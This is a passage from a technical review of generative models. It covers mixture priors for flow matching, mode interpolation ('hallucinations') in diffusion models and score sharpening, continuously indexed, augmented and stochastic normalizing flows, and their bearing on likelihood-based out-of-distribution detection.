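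Averaged over four simulated tasks, the robot performed the requested behaviour in 96% of trials with the new source, compared with 94% when the velocity network received the label directly and 74% with a mixture source fitted without labels. Task success was high with all three methods, so they differed mainly in control. On three tasks with a real robot, the new source achieved 84% control, compared with 41% for the network that received the label. In an ablation on a cube-pushing task, switching from fixed to adaptive separation raised control over the two behaviours from 86% and 85% to 99% and 100%.

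Labels account for some of the benefit, as in the experiments of Kamoi and Kobayashi and of Feng and colleagues. The method also requires a fixed list of behaviours before training. Its results show that separate source components can make clusters easier to select, but do not measure the density between behaviours.

*Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* (Rubbi, Akbarnejad and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture source to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes absent from the training data. A network predicts the mixture from a description of the treatment, and the flow then corrects the mixture's errors. Training also pulls each mixture towards the corresponding data. Similar treatments receive similar sources, which makes it easier to extrapolate to a new treatment.

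For gene-expression data, the gains were small. The energy distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, fell from 16.2 to 15.9 on one dataset and from 9.0 to 8.5 on another. For features computed from cell images, it fell from 18.9 to 2.4 and from 20.6 to 1.7.

Several components seem to matter, because a version with only one component did worse on a test with rotated letters. On image features, the energy distance with the standard Gaussian source grew more than tenfold as the number of coordinates rose from 50 to 500, while it stayed stable with the predicted mixture. But these large gains may come mostly from starting close to the data, since a source far from the data would do badly even if the data had only one cluster.

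### Mode interpolation in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise to the data. At each noise level, it estimates the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. *Guidance Without Labels* (2026) notes that with a Gaussian source, a simple formula converts the score into the flow-matching velocity. The score, like the velocity, therefore has to change steeply between clusters.

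Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found that diffusion models often generate samples between neighbouring clusters, where the data have almost no density. They call this mode interpolation and attribute it to the learned score being too smooth between the clusters. The problem did not occur when they sampled with the exact score of a Gaussian mixture. They define a hallucination, such as a hand with six fingers, as a sample from a region where the data density is zero or negligible.

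Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through the smallest possible case, with training data consisting of the two points −1 and 1. After the addition of noise with variance t, the exact score is

(tanh(x/t) − x)/t

As t shrinks, the tanh term approaches a jump at zero, and deterministic denoising takes every starting point except zero to −1 or 1. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned a smoother score, which stayed close to the exact one near the two data points but followed a straight line between −1 + δ and 1 − δ. Chen proves that, with δ = κ√t for a suitable constant κ, such a score is nearly the smoothest that fits the training objective to within a small error.

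Because of the straight segment, some samples end up between the two training examples. A point x that starts on the segment ends at x/(1 − δ). If denoising starts from a low noise level, the share of samples that end between the examples is about Φ(−κ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. This is 16% for κ = 1, 2.3% for κ = 2 and 0.1% for κ = 3.

Chen regards this smoothing as useful, because a model with the exact score of a finite training set can only reproduce its training examples. Interpolation is harmful only if the points in between are invalid. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025), Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues note that interpolating between skin tones gives valid hands, while interpolating between finger positions can give a hand with the wrong number of fingers.

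The method therefore sharpens the score only in selected directions. At each denoising step, a classifier identifies the most likely class for the current noisy image, and the sampler moves the image towards that class. This removed 74% and 73% of the faulty images on two sets of geometric shapes and 45% on a set of hands. Guidance towards a class fixed at the start removed 11% on the first shape set and 18% on the hands, and slightly increased the number of faulty images on the second shape set.

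*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) also leaves the trained model unchanged. It subtracts a multiple of the score's second derivative during sampling, which makes the score's transitions steeper. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a training penalty on scores that change too slowly. The table gives the percentage of samples that each paper counts as faulty.

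| Method | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandran and colleagues | Three clusters on a line | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| Chandran and colleagues | Clusters in the plane | 1.63% | 0.37% |
| Chandran and colleagues | Geometric shapes | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Three clusters on a line | 0.0052% | 0.0027% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | 25 clusters in the plane | 1.18% | 1.08% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Geometric shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
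| Bhosale and colleagues | Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% |

The starting rates for geometric shapes differ too much to rank the two methods from the table. For hands, Bhosale and colleagues report a fall from 11.0% to 5.0% in one comparison and from 23.3% to 5.2% in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Sharpening does not always turn a faulty image into a good one. When Chandran and colleagues used it to reduce the share of images with repeated shapes from 6.0% to 2.1%, the share of blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3% and the share of good images stayed at 92%. Sharpening pushed samples out of the region between clusters but did not reliably bring them into a cluster.

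Bhosale and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. For three clusters on a line, they made the learned score smoother by strengthening the penalty on large weights or by using less training data. Each change produced more samples between the clusters. This supports the smoothing explanation, though a smaller training set also makes the score less accurate in other ways.

### Sampling a point and giving it high likelihood

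The percentages in the table are shares of probability, not likelihoods. Bhosale and colleagues' one-dimensional experiment has clusters centred at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, each with standard deviation 0.035. They count a sample as faulty if it lies more than six standard deviations from every centre, which leaves two gaps between the clusters, each 0.08 wide. Before the correction, about 52 samples in a million were faulty. Even if all of them fell in the two gaps, the average density there would be about 0.0003, compared with 3.8 at the cluster centres.

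That density is less than 1/11,000 of the peak density, so a likelihood threshold would easily reject points that have it. But it could still be far above the true density, which is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at the middle of a gap. A model that assigned the average gap density there would overestimate the log-density by more than 15 nats. Bhosale and colleagues prove a lower bound on a diffusion model's density at a given distance from the data, and the bound is larger when the score is smoother. It is always positive but can be extremely small, so it does not imply that points between clusters have high likelihood.

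For images, the share of faulty samples gives even less information about likelihood. Six-fingered hands could make up 5% of a model's samples and still have lower densities than normal hands if they vary in more ways. Conversely, image models assign high densities to SVHN house numbers and to the cartoon-like images of Karczewski and colleagues, but almost never generate them.

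## Changing the map instead of the prior

Mixture and resampled priors put the gap between clusters into the latent space and keep the map invertible. Another group of models keeps the single Gaussian but drops the requirement that one fixed map pair each data point with exactly one latent point. This can make the bridges between clusters much thinner, but most of these models no longer provide an exact likelihood, which makes them harder to use for detecting OOD inputs.

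### A family of maps

Cornish and colleagues introduced continuously indexed flows (CIFs) in the same paper as their theorem on stretching. A CIF has a family of invertible maps F(·; u), one for each value of a continuous index u. To generate a sample, the computer does the following:

1. It draws z from the Gaussian prior.
2. It draws u from another Gaussian, whose mean and variance a network computes from z.
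3. It outputs x = F(z; u).

In their experiments, the family had the form

F(z; u) = f(exp(−s(u)) · z − t(u))

where f is a layer of an ordinary flow and a small network computes the scale s and the shift t from u. The full model stacks several such layers, each with its own index.

The index can move probability that would otherwise form a bridge. Suppose f crosses a gap 10 units wide with slope 100. Latent points within 0.05 of zero, which hold 4.0% of the probability, then land in the gap. Now let the index u be z plus a tiny amount of noise, and let it shift the latent point by 0.1 tanh(90u) before f acts. A point at z = 0.02, which f alone would send to x = 2, moves to about 0.115 and lands in the right-hand cluster. Only points within about 0.005 of zero, with about 0.4% of the probability, still land in the gap. For any fixed u the shift is constant, so every map in the family still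 has slope 100 in the gap.

Cornish and colleagues prove that a CIF can match a target exactly, whatever the prior's topology, if varying u can send each z to every possible data point and the distribution of u given z is unrestricted. The proof constructs this distribution by sampling a data point from the target, independently of z, and choosing a value of the index u that sends z there.

Cornish and colleagues use a Gaussian index in their experiments, which leaves part of the obstruction in place. The index is a mean plus scaled Gaussian noise, so x is a continuous function of z and the noise together. The possible outputs therefore still form one connected set, and the isoperimetric bound still holds, with L now the Lipschitz constant of this combined function. In the example, L is about 1,000 instead of 100. The index still helps because the networks that provide the extra steepness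 need no inverse, so a residual flow's cap on stretching does not apply to them. Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that their index may not be flexible enough to reach the target exactly.

### A bound in place of the likelihood

For a given x and u, the joint density has an exact formula:

p(x, u) = prior(z) · p(u | z) · |det J(x; u)|

Here z = F⁻¹(x; u), and J is the Jacobian of the inverse map with u held fixed. Many pairs of z and u lead to the same x, so the likelihood of x is the integral of this expression over all u. Papamakarios and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of flows with u as the component label. The integral generally has no closed form.

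Training therefore uses another network, q(u | x), to guess which indices could have produced x, and maximises a lower bound:

E_q[log p(x, u) − log q(u | x)] ≤ log p(x)

The shortfall is the KL divergence between the guess q(u | x) and the true distribution of u given x. With several layers, the algorithm draws an index for the last layer, inverts that layer, and repeats this back to the first, so computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. At test time it draws m sets of indices, averages the ratios p(x, u)/q(u | x) and takes the logarithm of the average. This estimate is too low on average but converges to the log-likelihood as m grows. Cornish and colleagues used m = 100.

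An index with a few discrete values would turn the integral into a sum, but the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. Ten choices in each of ten layers give ten billion terms. Cornish and colleagues describe an earlier model, RAD, that avoids this by dividing the data space into regions that only one map can reach. Its density jumps at the borders between regions, which makes training very difficult, and its published results cover only two-dimensional data.

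A CIF thus changes both the samples and the density, and its likelihood can no longer be computed exactly. The bound used instead could mislead an OOD detector, because training tightens it only at training examples. If q is a poor approximation on an unfamiliar input, the estimate falls below the model's true density there. Detection could then look better at small m than at large m, although the density is the same.

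### Results against residual flows

Cornish and colleagues compared CIFs built from residual layers with ordinary residual flows on five standard data sets. The table gives average test log-likelihoods in nats, where higher is better.

| Data set | Residual flow, 10 layers | Residual flow, 100 layers | CIF, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | −2.73 | 0.48 | 1.60 |
| GAS | 4.16 | 10.57 | 12.12 |
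| HEPMASS | −20.68 | −16.67 | −13.74 |
| MINIBOONE | −14.2 | −11.16 | −8.10 |
| BSDS300 | 123.51 | 148.05 | 160.50 |

The CIFs had at most 4.5% more parameters than the 10-layer flows and about a tenth as many as the 100-layer flows. On POWER, GAS and BSDS300, the 100-layer flows had not converged when training stopped, so their results might have improved with more training.

Removing bridges between clusters can hardly explain gains this large. The smallest gain over the 10-layer flows is 4.33 nats, on POWER. If misplaced probability were that flow's only error, 98.7% of its probability would have to be misplaced. The index probably also helps the model fit the shape of the data within and around the clusters.

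Flows without a cap on stretching benefited less. Masked autoregressive flows, which transform each coordinate using the ones before it, gained between 0.3 and 2.8 nats. Neural spline flows, which transform each coordinate with a flexible curve, gained 0.47 and 0.75 nats on two data sets and changed by less than 0.1 on the other three, with equal parameter counts.

On CIFAR-10, a CIF with 5.6 million parameters scored 3.334 bits per dimension, against 3.422 for a residual flow with 6.2 million (lower is better). Each figure comes from a single training run.

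### Extra dimensions

A neural ODE moves its input along a learned velocity field, as a continuous flow does. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, point out that on a line such a model cannot swap the points −1 and 1, because their paths would have to cross. They append zeros to each input so that the paths can pass each other in the extra dimensions. This raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 60.6%, and the augmented network took about half as many evaluations of the velocity field to reach the same training loss. But these networks classified images rather than modeling densities. Data with appended zeros lie on a flat sheet with no volume in the larger space, so they have no density there.

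*Augmented Normalizing Flows* (Huang, Dinh and Courville, 2020) appends Gaussian noise e instead and fits an invertible flow to the pair (x, e). The density of the pair is exact, but the likelihood of x alone requires an integral over e. The paper maximises a lower bound and estimates the likelihood by averaging over several draws of the noise. Augmentation therefore changes both the samples and the density and loses the exact likelihood, as a continuous index does.

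The simplest such model is a VAE with Gaussian noise in its encoder and decoder. It has one step that transforms the noise given x and one that transforms x given the transformed noise. On a one-dimensional mixture, this version failed to separate two clusters, while a version with five repetitions of both steps came much closer. On CIFAR-10, a larger model reached 3.05 bits per dimension, compared with 3.09 for Flow++, the best of the earlier flows that Huang and colleagues list.

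In their paper on resampled priors, Stimper, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato note that the topological constraints remain in the larger space, while the distribution of x alone can be arbitrarily complex. Strictly, the claim about x is truer of holes than of clusters. Discarding the extra coordinates is a projection, like casting a shadow. It can create a hole, as when a coil of wire casts a ring-shaped shadow, but it cannot split a connected object into separate pieces. Discarding coordinates also doesn't stretch distances, so the isoperimetric bound still applies to the full map.

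The likelihood can still be computed exactly if the extra dimensions influence the data but the data do not influence them, as in *Enhanced Distribution Modelling via Augmented Architectures For Neural ODE Flows* (2023). The map between the original dimensions then stays smooth and invertible, so the topological limits remain.

A few layers avoid both problems. *SurVAE Flows* (2020) provides a framework for combining invertible layers with random ones and with layers that send several data points to the same latent point. One of these layers takes absolute values. If the data form mirror-image clusters at −6 and 6, replacing x with |x| leaves one cluster for an ordinary flow to fit, and a coin toss chooses the sign during generation. The likelihood of x is half the flow's density at |x|. The flow doesn't need a steep map, because the coin toss determines which cluster each sample falls in.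 Kelly, Piedras and colleagues (2023), in *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows*, caution that such layers require prior knowledge of the data's symmetries.

### Random steps between layers

A stochastic normalizing flow alternates invertible layers with random steps. Wu, Köhler and Noé (2020) designed it in *Stochastic Normalizing Flows* for physics problems where the target density is known up to a constant. The invertible layers move probability over long distances. The random steps make small moves that favour points of higher density under a blend of the prior and the target, and this blend gradually shifts towards the target. Samples that an invertible layer has left in a gap between clusters therefore tend to drift into a cluster.

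Many random paths can end at the same x, so the likelihood is an integral over all of them. Wu and colleagues avoid computing this integral by weighting each path by its probability when run backwards from the target, divided by its probability when run forwards from the prior. The weights give correct averages over the target and a bound for training. But the random steps change both the samples and the density, and the exact likelihood is no longer available.

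In a test with two clusters, a RealNVP left a bridge between them whose position depended on how training started. Adding random steps halved the error in the estimated log density, from 1.2 to 0.6, when the samples were weighted. Without the weights, the error stayed at 1.5. For the molecule alanine dipeptide, the random steps reduced the KL divergences for five angles with several preferred values from 0.79–3.82 to 0.12–0.36. In one set of experiments, adding 10 to 20 steps per invertible layer only doubled the amount of computation.

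There is no formula for the density of photographs, so an image model would have to learn the target density for the random steps. *Generalized Normalizing Flows via Markov Chains* (2021) shows that VAEs fit the same framework as learned random layers. Kelly and colleagues say it is not settled why randomness helps, and note that layers without added noise can also produce sharp boundaries.

### Steering samples after training

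Coeurdoux and colleagues leave a trained flow as it is and change only how the computer draws samples from it. Their method produces a chain of latent points, each depending on the one before. Some moves are small Langevin steps, which combine random noise with a push towards higher values of

prior(z) / V(z)

where V(z) is the factor by which the map to data space expands volume at z. Other moves propose a new point z′ from the Gaussian and accept it with probability V(z)/V(z′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. If V is 1 at the current point and 100 at a candidate in the gap, the chain accepts the candidate only 1% of the time.

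On mixtures of Gaussians in the plane, the KL divergence fell from 0.263 to 0.057 with two clusters and from 1.764 to 0.151 with nine. Glow's image quality improved modestly, with the FID falling from 44.6 to 43.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 15.8 to 14.1 on CelebA.

Unlike ordinary samples, the chain's samples don't follow the flow's density p(x). The chain's latent points have density proportional to prior(z)/V(z), and mapping them to data space divides by V again, so the samples have density proportional to p(x)/V. If V is 100 in the gap and 1 in the clusters, the probability of a bridge falls from 4% to about 0.04%. But dividing by V also distorts the clusters. If one of two equally likely clusters on a line is twice as wide as the other, V is about twice as large there, and the chain visits the wider cluster only a third of the time.

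Coeurdoux and colleagues also report that bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 improved from 3.35 to 3.08. They computed these figures from generated samples, so the improvement shows that the sampler picks likelier images, not that the flow fits real photographs better. The likelihood can still be computed exactly, but its errors remain, so a Glow that gives house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs will still do so.

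### Unfamiliar inputs

A limited search found no test of continuously indexed, augmented or stochastic flows on the likelihoods of OOD images. The closest study is *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows* (Dirmeier, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which trained a network to predict where simulated people would go next, fitted flows to the network's internal features, and then changed the rules of the simulation. One flow was fully invertible, while the other discarded some coordinates on the way to the latent space and modelled them with a Gaussian conditioned on the rest.

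To detect a change, they compared the average likelihoods of 100 random points from the old data and 100 from the new. For one change, the average p-value was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with the invertible flow and 9 × 10⁻²⁵ with the model that has discarding layers, so both detected it easily. The result is weak evidence about topology, because the second model is also an ordinary invertible flow with a Gaussian prior. Writing the Gaussian as a mean plus scaled noise turns each discarding layer into two coupling steps. The experiment also tested groups of points and used features. Kirichenko and colleagues found with images that ordinary flows detect unfamiliar inputs much better on features than on pixels.

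VAEs provide indirect evidence, since CIFs and augmented flows both generalise them. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports that the likelihoods of a VAE trained on house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.982 for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.213, far below chance, for detecting images of a single colour. Glow and the continuous flows in *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) also assign high likelihoods to single-colour images, so the problem occurs with and without a single invertible map.

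The entropy calculation of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem applies to any density, including a CIF's. On CIFAR-10, the CIF's log-likelihood is about 190 nats per image higher than the larger residual flow's, while Glow's log-likelihood was about 2,300 nats higher for house numbers than for photographs. The CIF might also raise the likelihood of house numbers, since its training does not penalise density there. Scoring SVHN with the CIFAR-10 models of Cornish and colleagues would test this directly, if m is large enough for the estimates to stabilise on both sets of images.
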